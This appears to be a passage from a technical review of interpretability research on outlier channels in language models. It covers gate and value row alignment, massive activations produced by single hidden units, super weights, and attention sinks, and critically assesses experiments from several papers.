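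whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The gate reading is about 10 on both tokens, where the slope of $\sigma$ is below 0.0001. Every assumption of the theorem holds to a very good approximation, and the rows remain perpendicular.

A single aligned unit can't do this task, which requires both positive and negative values. The unit's value is $p\,\text{Swish}(p)$, which is never negative, or, if the rows are opposite, $-p\,\text{Swish}(p)$, which is never positive.

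Two aligned units can compute $x_1 x_2$ together, because $x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14\left[(x_2 + x_1)^2 - (x_2 - x_1)^2\right]$. Each unit computes one of the squares, and their down weights have opposite signs. But with open gates and the best division of length among rows and down weights, the pair has a total squared length of about 3.8, compared with 3 for the single perpendicular unit. So in this task weight decay favours perpendicular rows over the aligned pair.

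### How small is the neglected term?

The proof also depends on dropping $z\sigma'(z)$ next to $\sigma(z)$. The two compare as follows:

| Gate reading $z$ | Term kept, $\sigma(z)$ | Term dropped, $z\sigma'(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.033 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

In support of the assumption, Fishman and colleagues report that after 200 billion tokens of training, the size of the gate reading in an outlier channel exceeded 1 on about 99 percent of tokens. But 1 is too low a threshold, because at $z = 1$ the dropped term is 27 percent of the one they keep, and the dropped term grows until $z$ is about 1.5.

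The histogram is better evidence, because only about 3.5 percent of its readings had a magnitude below 2.7. Many of the rest could be large enough to make the dropped term negligible. However, the histogram covers only one channel and one batch. It also combines positive and negative readings, so it doesn't show how often the gate was open, and it was recorded after most of the alignment had already happened.

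Related evidence from other models is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that Swish leaves the gate readings of spike tokens nearly unchanged in the Llama 2 7B layers that create and remove massive activations, so the gates that matter are open. Mao and colleagues checked this in six models and found it approximately true in only one. However, Sun and colleagues compared the whole vector of gate readings before and after Swish, so a model could fail such a test and still have an outlier channel with a wide-open gate.

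The assumption that the weights are at a stationary point is harder to defend. The alignment developed between 125 and 210 billion tokens, roughly 6 to 10 percent of the way through a 2-trillion-token run. The rows were changing quickly then, but the theorem describes weights that have stopped changing. Fishman and colleagues suggest that the gate row first grows past a critical length, and alignment then proceeds rapidly. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't describe how the weights change during training, so it can't be used to predict when the rapid alignment begins or how long it takes.

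### The shortest weights for one input direction

Suppose a unit must produce a fixed large value on inputs that all lie along one direction. Its output depends on the input only through the input's dot products with the gate row and the value row. Any part of a row perpendicular to the input adds length without changing either dot product. The smallest weights that produce the value therefore have both rows along the input direction, which makes the rows parallel or opposite.

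For example, suppose the input has length 5 and the channel's value must be 100. If the gate and value rows both point along the input and have length 2, each has a dot product of 10 with it. Swish barely changes the gate's 10, so the channel's value is about 100. The squared lengths of the two rows add up to 8. If the rows are instead perpendicular, with the input halfway between them, each needs a length of 2.83 to give the same dot products, and the total rises to 16.

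The argument works for any gate function and doesn't require the gates to be wide open. It also agrees with the repaired theorem, because $A$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue when there is only one input direction.

Real units must also have small outputs on other inputs, which can make their gate and value rows less aligned. Suppose a second input direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the first, and the unit must output zero there. Only one row needs to be perpendicular to the second direction. If the gate row stays along the first direction and the value row becomes perpendicular to the second, the cosine between the rows is still 0.98. If the cosine between the inputs is 0.7, the cosine between the rows falls to 0.71. So alignment should be strong when the inputs on which a unit must have a large output are similar to one another and clearly different from the rest.

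Outlier channels that respond only to spike tokens may well fit this description. Sun and colleagues found that the coordinates carrying massive activations in Llama 2 7B all respond to nearly the same input direction. The argument does not explain why a model needs a large value on that direction, and it does not apply to a unit that multiplies two different features.

### What changes with AdamW

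Llama 2's training settings use AdamW, whose weight decay differs from the L2 penalty in the theorem. The Adam optimizer keeps a running estimate $s_i$ of the typical gradient size for each weight and divides that weight's step by it. With an L2 penalty, the pull towards zero is part of the gradient, so Adam divides it by $s_i$ too. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{s_i} - \eta\,\lambda\, w_i ,$$

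where $m_i$ is a running average of the loss gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. Each step then shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

As a result, the weights settle where the average gradient of weight $i$ is about $-\lambda s_i w_i$, as if each weight had its own penalty of strength $\lambda s_i$. The gate and value rows generally have different values of $s_i$, so the two equations in the proof no longer share the same symmetric matrix. Exactly equal or opposite rows therefore generally don't solve them, even when all tokens push the unit in the same direction.

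The gate and value rows can still align approximately, because on each token both of their gradients are multiples of the input $x_n$. If one input direction dominates both gradients, $s_i$ is roughly proportional to the size of the input's coordinate $i$ in both rows. Adam's division by $s_i$ then removes the differences in size and keeps the signs, so both rows move along the same pattern of signs, in either the same or opposite directions. They end up aligned with each other, although not exactly with the input.

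In this account, decay plays a secondary role by slowly removing the unrelated random components the two rows had at initialization. With common settings for a model of this size ($\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4 million tokens per step), decay alone shrinks a weight to 37 percent of its size in about 33,000 steps, or 130 billion tokens. That is close to when Fishman and colleagues saw the jump, but with only one run at one decay strength, the match could be a coincidence.

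They also argue that even very weak regularization aligns the rows, and that weaker regularization aligns them more strongly because it allows them to grow longer. But weaker decay takes longer to erase the rows' initial components, so a training run might end before they align. If gradients alone can align the rows, some alignment should also occur in models trained without weight decay.

### Evidence from other models

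Meta's finished Llama 2 7B provides the best independent confirmation that the alignment exists. Sun and colleagues found that the gate and value rows were "highly collinear" in hidden units with unusually large down-projection weights on the coordinates that carry massive activations. They note that earlier researchers had seen the same. But a finished model doesn't show when or why the rows aligned, and this one has the same architecture as the model Fishman and colleagues trained.

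Another of their measurements indicates roughly how close the alignment is. With open gates, each coordinate of the layer's output is a quadratic function of the input, described by a symmetric matrix. One hidden unit contributes two nonzero eigenvalues to this matrix, proportional to $\cos\varphi + 1$ and $\cos\varphi - 1$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the unit's gate and value rows. These eigenvalues have equal size and opposite sign when the rows are perpendicular, and one of them vanishes when the rows align. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, Sun and colleagues found one eigenvalue that was orders of magnitude larger than the others. If a single unit supplies nearly all of such a matrix, a ratio of 100 or more between the sizes of its two eigenvalues implies a cosine of at least 0.98 in absolute value.

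In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the absolute cosine between each unit's gate and value rows during training, in models that used a 4-bit number format. They averaged it over each layer. The average rose steadily in a Qwen model. It stayed lower in a model with a different attention mechanism, and that model also had fewer outliers.

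This replicates part of the original finding by showing that alignment increases during training in another model family, but a layer's average is weak evidence about its outlier channels. In a layer with 6,000 units, one unit whose cosine goes from 0 to 1 raises the average by less than 0.0002. A clear rise in the average therefore requires changes in many units. Mild alignment may be common among ordinary units, which would make it less distinctive of outliers. Dong and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation that weight decay causes alignment, but any other process that aligns the rows would produce the same curve.

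Liang and colleagues also blame extreme activations on collinear weights, but their main account concerns different vectors. They start from an ungated layer with an up matrix $A$ and a down matrix $B$, and ignore the activation function. (This $A$ has no connection with the matrix in the theorem.) If $b_k$ is row $k$ of $B$, output coordinate $k$ is

$$y_k = b_k^\top A x = \sum_i s_i\,(b_k^\top u_i)(v_i^\top x),$$

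where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $A$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. The coordinate becomes extreme when $b_k$ points along one of the output directions and the token points along the matching input direction.

They tested this on an image model with GELU layers, in which one output had a value of 880. The largest singular value was 18.19, and the two dot products were −9.18 and −5.62. The product of all three is 938, and including GELU reduced the prediction to 884, within 0.5% of the actual value. However, this test involves alignment between the up and down matrices. For SwiGLU models, Liang and colleagues write that alignment between gate and value rows amplifies the effect, but they cite Fishman and colleagues for this and don't measure it themselves, so their paper is not an independent replication.

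They also argue that extreme activations do not depend on the data. A trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced values above 1,000 in most layers even when its input was random noise, while an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. The trained weights can therefore produce extreme values without meaningful text. But those weights were learned from text, so the experiment cannot rule out that the training data caused them to take this form.

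Liang and colleagues also measured the outputs of whole layers in GPT-2 models, which have no gate rows. The largest values reached 24,563 in the medium-sized model and 32,889 in the 1.6-billion-parameter model during training. Extreme values in the residual stream can therefore arise without alignment between gate and value rows.

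## Does a single hidden unit produce a massive activation?

A massive activation enters the residual stream in the output of a feed-forward layer. That output is the sum of the down-projection matrix's columns, each weighted by one hidden unit's value, so the activation could come from a single unit or from small contributions by thousands. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single unit accounts for nearly all of it. In five other models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three units together appear to produce it.

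The responsible layer is easy to find because the change is abrupt. Sun and colleagues recorded the three largest residual coordinates after every layer of several models. In Llama 2 7B, these values jump at the second of 32 feed-forward layers, stay almost constant, and fall back at the 31st. In Qwen3 8B, the jump comes at the seventh of 36. The layers between the jump and the fall typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activation to these coordinates.

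### An open gate makes the output quadratic

Treating the gates as open, Sun and colleagues drop Swish from the formula when they analyse spike tokens in the layers that create or remove massive activations. Let $h$ be the normalized input, let $g_i$ and $v_i$ be the gate and value rows of hidden unit $i$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the entry of its down column for residual coordinate $k$. The layer's output in that coordinate is then

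$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(v_i^\top h) = h^\top U_k\, h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i v_i^\top .$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, doesn't change the output. The eigenvectors of $S_k$ are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue is the weight in $y_k$ on the input's squared component along that direction. For example, a unit whose gate and value rows are both $(3, 0)$ and whose down entry is 2 adds $18h_1^2$ to the output. If it is the only unit, $S_k$ has eigenvalue 18 for the direction $(1, 0)$ and 0 for the perpendicular direction.

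In Llama 2 7B, $U_k$ is exceptionally large for the coordinates that carry massive activations, and only in the layers that create or remove them. For these coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and the input, then

$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

because RMSNorm gives the input a length of $\sqrt d$. (The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, apparently dropping the square.)

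This makes the output very selective. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 residual coordinates, so the cosine between a random input and $s$ is typically about 1/64, and $d\cos^2\theta$ is about 1. For an input with a cosine of 0.5, $d\cos^2\theta$ is 1,024. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues find that this map steers the token towards $s$, which they call the trigger direction.

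The quadratic form gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, but a real unit with aligned rows has an open gate for only one of them. The formula therefore describes the layer only for inputs that open the relevant gates.

The coordinates that carry massive activations share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. A single hidden unit would produce this pattern, because its contributions to every $S_k$ come from the same gate and value rows and differ only in the down entry. Several units with similar rows would also produce it, because their contributions to $S_k$ would add up to one large eigenvalue. Sun and colleagues don't report how much each unit with collinear rows and large down entries contributes.

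### Coordinate 894 and hidden unit 1417

Mao and colleagues calculated such shares for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They started from the large value of about 8.8 that the first token has in coordinate 894 of the second feed-forward layer's input. As this coordinate grows, the output approaches its square times a fixed vector, which is a weighted sum of normalized down columns. The coefficient of unit $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = (\text{gate weight}) \times (\text{value weight}) \times (\text{length of the down column})$$

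if the unit's gate weight on coordinate 894 is positive, and zero otherwise. Only the weights enter this calculation.

Unit 1417 accounts for 0.9998 of the sum of all squared coefficients, so the root of the summed squares of the other 8,191 coefficients is 1.4 percent of unit 1417's coefficient. The sine of the angle between the full weighted sum and unit 1417's down column is only 0.0055, so the other units' small contributions don't add up to something larger, as they could if many of their down columns were similar.

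Other input coordinates don't have this property. Mao and colleagues measured how concentrated the coefficients are for each of the 2,048 coordinates, and coordinate 894 scored highest. Its score corresponds to one unit, whereas the average score corresponds to about 450 units with equal squared coefficients.

These figures describe the limit in which coordinate 894 is much larger than everything else. The evidence for actual first tokens is less precise. The cosine between unit 1417's down column and the layer's average output on first tokens exceeded 0.9 in absolute value, so more than 81 percent of that average's squared length lies along the column of one unit out of 8,192.

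### Is coordinate 894 a switch?

To test the effect of the coordinate, Mao and colleagues replaced the layer's input with random numbers from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and gave each a random sign. The output had massive activations when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. With heavier-tailed distributions, which produce larger maximum values, the largest output in the coordinate 894 test rose from about 40 to about 400.

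A large value in coordinate 894 is therefore enough to produce a massive activation, even if the rest of the input is meaningless. But a second experiment, on ten natural sentences, suggests that a real token doesn't need a large value there. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token with various values and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next attention layer. Without any change, the share was 0.89. It stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below.

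The other 2,047 coordinates probably explain this result. Each had a magnitude below 2 in the example that Mao and colleagues show, but together they can contribute substantially to unit 1417's gate and value readings. Suppose they contribute as much to each reading as a value of $r$ in coordinate 894 would, so that both readings are proportional to $c + r$ when that coordinate is set to $c$. The gate then closes when $c$ falls below $-r$, which would put $r$ between 2.5 and 7.5. Setting the coordinate to zero would leave between 5 and 21 percent of the massive activation. That may still be enough to dominate the normalized vector and keep attracting attention, so the share of attention is a poor measure of the massive activation's size.

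Mao and colleagues conclude that a single input coordinate controls the massive activation, but their results fit better with the trigger direction that Sun and colleagues describe. Coordinate 894 would be a large component of that direction.

Rotating the residual stream could spread the trigger direction over many coordinates, so that none stood out, but unit 1417's activation would stay the same. The concentration on one hidden unit therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of residual axes.

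### Two or three units in other models

Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models. The table gives the input coordinate they identified, with the sign of the values that trigger a massive activation, and the hidden units whose down columns match the output. Its last column gives the cosine between the whole vector of gate readings before and after Swish on first tokens. (Layer and unit numbers start at 0, so layer 1 is the second.)

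| Model | Layer | Input coordinate | Hidden units | Gate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 | 894 (+) | 1417 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1 | 310 (+) | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1 | 717 (+) | 2427, 198 | 0.92 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 2 (−) | 0, 2 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 4626 (−) | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1395 (−) | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 |

The sign is arbitrary, since flipping the sign of a residual coordinate throughout the network leaves its predictions unchanged. The models are also less diverse than they appear from their names, because DeepSeek-R1-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further and QwQ-32B belongs to the Qwen family.

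The small numbers of units partly reflect the method. Mao and colleagues took the three units with the largest coefficients in each model and kept those whose down column had an absolute cosine above 0.9 with the average output. This procedure can't find more than three units, and it excludes units that matter but write a different pattern. The close match still makes it unlikely that hundreds of units contributed unrelated patterns, but more than three units with similar columns could have contributed.

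In QwQ-32B, several of the input coordinates that differed most between first and second tokens already carried massive activations from the residual stream. Mao and colleagues skipped these and chose the next coordinate that did not. They acknowledge that explaining some models may require several coordinates.

### Which gates have to be open?

The quadratic account assumes an open gate, but Mao and colleagues object that only LLaMA-2-7B comes close to meeting that assumption. Even in that model, Swish shortened the vector of gate readings to 81 percent of its original length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Swish shortened it to 16 percent and greatly changed its direction.

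These measurements show that many gates are closed, but the massive activation depends on only a few gates. Suppose a layer has 8,192 units, with a gate reading of 20 in one unit and −5 in all the others. Swish leaves the 20 almost unchanged and turns each −5 into −0.03. The cosine between the vectors before and after Swish is only 0.19, and the length falls to 4 percent of its original value. The quadratic formula is still almost exact for the unit with the reading of 20, so it describes the massive activation well if that unit produces it.

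The gates of the dominant units are very probably open. Swish of a negative number never exceeds 0.28 in magnitude, so a unit with a closed gate could produce a massive activation of 400 only if its value reading times its down weight exceeded 1,400. Mao and colleagues' theorem also relies on open gates. As the input coordinate grows, Swish approaches the identity for units with a positive gate weight and zero for those with a negative one. Reporting the dominant units' gate readings separately would show whether their gates are open.

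The objection does apply to using $U_k$ for the whole layer, because this matrix includes every unit as though its gate were open. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it would include many contributions that the layer doesn't make. Sun and colleagues report the sizes of these matrices for Llama models, which have the highest gate cosines in the table. For other models, the sum should include only units whose gates are open on spike tokens. The trigger direction and the quadratic growth remain after that correction.

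### Super weights

An earlier search for single important weights had already found some of these units. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one prompt through a model and looked for a down projection with an extreme value in both its input and its output. The input value identifies a hidden unit and the output value identifies a residual coordinate. Together they identify one entry of the down projection, which the researchers called a super weight. The researchers then set that entry to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared.

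In Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, they found a single super weight, which connects hidden unit 7003 to residual coordinate 3968. Setting it to zero reduced the massive activation by 75 percent, so most of it, though not all, came through this one weight. The effect on the model was severe:

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
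| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Restoring the massive activation recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, but perplexity remained above 700, so losing the massive activation accounts for only part of the damage. The down projection uses the same weight on every token, so setting that weight to zero also changes what unit 7003 adds on ordinary tokens.

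Yu and colleagues published the locations of super weights in nine models, and these can be grouped by hidden unit. Four models have all their listed super weights in one hidden unit, and the other five have them in two to four. OLMo-7B has four such units, each in a different layer. Phi-3-mini has the most super weights, six, but they belong to only two hidden units, which are in different layers and each write to the same three residual coordinates.

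Yu and colleagues list one super weight in Llama 2 7B, in hidden unit 7890 of layer 1. Mao and colleagues started from the weights on an input coordinate rather than from extreme activations, and they also found this unit, along with one other in the same layer.

Later researchers confirmed the damage, but their attempts to extend the finding to more models gave mixed results. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in each, and in OLMo-1B it went from 13 to 47,951. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions associated with the largest spikes in every sample, so the locations don't depend on one prompt.

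For five other models without published super weight locations, Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest down-projection weights to zero instead. This had practically no effect. The perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, stayed at 11.96. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were larger than those in OLMo-1B, so the size of a weight doesn't show whether it is a super weight.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models suffer this kind of damage. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they did not search these five models for extreme activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the natural candidates for deletion are the large entries in unit 1417's down column, but the experiment doesn't show whether the two deleted weights were among them.

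*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a very small set of experts that the models can't work properly without. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) then looked for individual super weights in mixture-of-experts models. All the models he tested had candidate super weights, but only a Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he set them to zero. Its three super weights were in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified.

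Wesel suggests that Qwen's way of balancing work between experts lets them specialize more, but he did not test this. His negative results also provide little evidence about whether the other models need their extreme values, because he had not found everything that produced the spikes. Some remained at the input or output of some down projections after he removed the candidate weights.

### Why one unit can cost less than several

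A penalty on squared weights provides one possible reason for the small number of units. Suppose a unit's gate and value rows both point along the trigger direction, with lengths $a$ and $b$, and its down column has length $c$. With the gate open and an input of fixed length, the size of the unit's output is proportional to $abc$. If the model needs a massive activation of a certain size, $abc$ must equal some number $P$. The squared lengths then satisfy

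$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 \;\ge\; 3\,(abc)^{2/3} = 3P^{2/3},$$

with equality when the three lengths are the same. If $k$ identical units share the output, each needs a product of only $P/k$, and their smallest total cost is

$$k \cdot 3\left(\frac{P}{k}\right)^{2/3} = 3P^{2/3}\,k^{1/3}.$$

Splitting the output evenly over $k$ units therefore multiplies the sum of squared lengths by $k^{1/3}$. For example, a single unit with a product of 8 has three lengths of 2, which give a sum of $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$. If eight units each have a product of 1, their lengths are all 1, and each unit contributes 3, for a total of 24. The sum is 26 percent larger with two units than with one, and 44 percent larger with three.

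An uneven split also has a higher penalty than a single unit, although an even split has the highest. If two units share the output, shifting some of it from the unit with the smaller share to the other reduces the total penalty, so the penalty favours widening any initial difference between them.

The preference arises because the output is a product of three adjustable lengths. In an ungated ReLU layer without bias terms, a unit has only an input row and a down column. The minimum penalty is then $8 + 8 = 16$ for one unit with a product of 8 and $8 \times 2 = 16$ for eight units with a product of 1 each, so the penalty does not favor one unit over many.

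The calculation assumes that the gates are wide open. Without this assumption, the advantage of using one unit grows, because smaller units have smaller gate readings, which Swish reduces by a larger fraction. A more restrictive assumption is that the model must produce one output pattern for one input direction. If the first token and a full stop needed different patterns, a single down column could not supply both. The calculation also compares finished solutions with equal loss, so it doesn't show that training reaches the single-unit solution.

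The largest gap is between this penalty and AdamW, which in effect penalizes each weight in proportion to its typical gradient size. In this example, the gradient for each length is proportional to the product of the other two, so a larger unit has larger gradients and a stronger effective penalty. If these gradients alone set the optimizer's scale, Adam would take equally large steps for every unit sharing the task, and decay would bring them to the same length, removing the preference for one unit. That preference could return if gradients from ordinary tokens determined most of the scale and were similar across units.

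The available measurements don't show which of these possibilities is correct. Massive activations do not require weight decay. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without it, and its activations reached 12,275, compared with 3,818 in the model trained with it. But they did not report how many hidden units produced either value. If weight decay explains the concentration, more units should contribute to the massive activation in the model trained without it.

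## What do the outlier channels encode?

The best-understood outlier channels are the hidden units that produce massive activations. They respond to a token's position or role in the text and hardly at all to its content. Sun and colleagues showed this most directly by placing each item in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checking whether it became a spike token:

| Model | Share that became spike tokens | Exceptions | Vocabulary size |
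|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.65% | 113 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.65% | 111 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.77% | 300 | 128,256 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.37% | 2,477 | 152,064 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.41% | 2,419 | 152,064 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.93% | 106 | 151,936 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.93% | 112 | 151,936 |

The same items rarely became spike tokens in later positions. Most exceptions were characters from scripts that the training data hardly contained. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, were still close to their starting values.

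The rest of the text also has little effect on the massive activation. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and passages to continue, with inputs ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The massive activation always appeared on the first token at the same layer, and from that layer on, the token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Qwen3-4B does not add a special start token, so the effect can't come from the fixed embedding of such a token.

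### How a feed-forward layer can tell that a token is first

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so it can only recognize the first token if an earlier attention layer has marked it. In attention, each token supplies a vector computed from its own contents, which one can think of as a message. A token receives a weighted average of the messages from itself and the tokens before it. For one attention head,

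$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, M x_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} = 1,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalized vector of token $j$, the matrix $M$ turns it into a message, and $a_{tj}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $j$. The first token has nothing before it, so its share for itself is 1 and its output is exactly $M x_1$.

This explains why the first token gets the same treatment in every text, but not why nearly all vocabulary items map close to the trigger direction. A linear map sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, so the embeddings must share a component that $M$ maps towards that direction. The exceptions fit this explanation, because an embedding that training rarely updated would not have acquired that component.

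A later token could also attend mainly to itself and receive the same mark. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found what prevents this in Llama 2. Attention scores compare a query vector from the receiving token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so heads give more weight to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself. The layer's outputs for first and later tokens form two cleanly separated groups, and the value of hidden unit 912 in the next feed-forward layer is enough to tell them apart perfectly.

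The large values come one layer later. Yona and colleagues ranked hidden units by the length of what each adds to the first token, then set the leading candidates to zero. This greatly reduced the length of the first token's vector. The units they identified match those that other researchers found by different methods:

| Model | Layer, counted from 0 | Hidden units | Also identified by |
|---|---|---|---|
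| Llama-7B | 2 | 7003 | Yu and colleagues, from extreme activations |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | Mao and colleagues, from input weights; Yu and colleagues found 7890 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | Mao and colleagues, in DeepSeek-R1-8B, a related model |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 | 7310, 8572 | |

### Repeated words and full stops

These units activate on long runs of one repeated word as well as on the first token, so "detects the first token" doesn't quite describe them. If a text has five ordinary tokens followed by 500 copies of the same word, and the last copy attends equally to everything, the five ordinary tokens get only 1 percent of its attention. These models put position into the queries and keys but not into the messages, so the average of 500 identical messages equals one of them. The last copy therefore receives almost exactly $Mx$, as it would if it were the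 first token.

Yona and colleagues prove that when a word is repeated, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the word on its own as the number of copies grows. In practice, they needed 450 repetitions to produce an attention sink in Llama-7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Setting the same hidden units to zero shortened the vectors of both the repeated tokens and the first token.

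These units seem to respond when early attention gives a token little besides its own message. This description covers both first tokens and repeated tokens, but it is incomplete. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce sinks in Llama 2, and the other models' first attention layers behaved differently from Llama 2's.

Delimiters can reach a similar state in the middle of a text. Sun and colleagues trace this to RMSNorm's learned scaling factor for each coordinate. In a toy model with two coordinates and factors of 2 and 0.5, a token vector along the first coordinate ends up with length 2.83, and one along the second with length 0.71. The embeddings of full stops and newlines point in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned factors, so they are unusually long after RMSNorm. In many early-layer heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it.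 Its attention update therefore comes mostly from its own vector and moves it towards the trigger direction, as happens with a first token.

This explanation does not easily account for Yang and colleagues' finding that only the first instance of a delimiter had extreme hidden values. A second full stop that attends to itself and to the earlier one still receives a full stop's message, so the first attention layer should treat the two almost identically. A later attention layer may distinguish them. Llama 2 7B has only one more attention layer before the feed-forward layer that produces the massive activation.

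Most delimiters probably never become spike tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines tokens at phrase and sentence boundaries, apparently in Llama-3.2-3B. These tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words, but their median value in the coordinates that carry massive activations was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words.

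### From a massive activation to an attention sink

When the residual stream contains a massive activation, normalization shrinks the token's other coordinates to near zero. Suppose a token has 4,096 residual coordinates, two with a value of 1,000 and the rest with values of 1 or −1. RMSNorm scales the vector to a length of 64, which turns the two large values into about 45 and the others into about ±0.045. The 4,094 small coordinates carry most of the information about the token's identity but make up 0.2 percent of the squared length. Two tokens with the same large values and unrelated small ones have a cosine similarity of about 0.998.

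Real models come close to this. In Llama 2 7B, spike tokens have varied vectors before the layer that creates massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between these vectors approached 1 after that layer.

Attention computes each token's key from this normalized vector. Since only a few coordinates matter, the keys of spike tokens usually lie in a space of just one or two dimensions and hardly change between texts. A head can therefore learn to produce queries that match this key in any text. If a spike token scores 7 higher than each of 100 other tokens, it gets 92 percent of the head's attention, because $e^7$ is about 1,097. Sun and colleagues found such queries in heads with attention sinks. In other heads, the queries are about as close to ordinary keys as to the spike token's key.

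A fixed target is useful because each head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Yona and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, that sinks store surplus attention while adding little to the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads.

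Late layers have to cancel the massive activation, because otherwise the final normalization would hide the token's identity from the part of the model that predicts the next token. In Llama 3 8B, the last feed-forward layer cancels it. Sun and colleagues attribute the cancellation in Qwen3 14B to an attention layer, so it doesn't always need a hidden unit. Shi and colleagues report new massive activations on the first token in the last two layers but don't explain them. These activations may be the cancellation, since Sun and colleagues place it in the last two feed-forward layers of the closely related Qwen3 8B.

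### Removing the spike

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) showed that setting a few massive activations to zero ruined a model's predictions, but setting them to their average over many texts had almost no effect. The predictions therefore depend on these activations being large, but hardly on how they vary from text to text.

Massive activations also cause attention sinks in at least some trained models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in Llama 3 8B that removed the first feed-forward layer's output for the first token only. The token's vector then stayed about the same length as other tokens' vectors instead of growing roughly a thousandfold, and no sinks formed at any depth. But the test removed more than the massive activation. Yona and colleagues found the responsible hidden units in the second feed-forward layer,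 so the test may work by erasing the signal those units respond to. The result also applies only to models that have learned to form sinks this way, since other models can be trained to have sinks without massive activations.

Shi and colleagues tested which parts of the first token's vector the attention layers need. In Qwen3-4B, they set some of the residual coordinates entering attention to zero for that token, beginning at the layer where the massive activation appears. They masked the coordinates with the largest learned RMSNorm factors first. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, with the mask applied either to an already fine-tuned model or throughout fine-tuning:

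| Share of coordinates masked | Mask added afterwards | Mask used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Masking 70 percent of the coordinates did no harm, so whatever the later layers need from this token must be in the remaining 30 percent. A comparison of masking methods suggests that this is the massive activation itself:

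| Coordinates masked | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 | 65.15 |
| Random | 56.02 | 57.52 | 53.67 |
| Largest activations | 49.24 | 29.10 | 51.14 |
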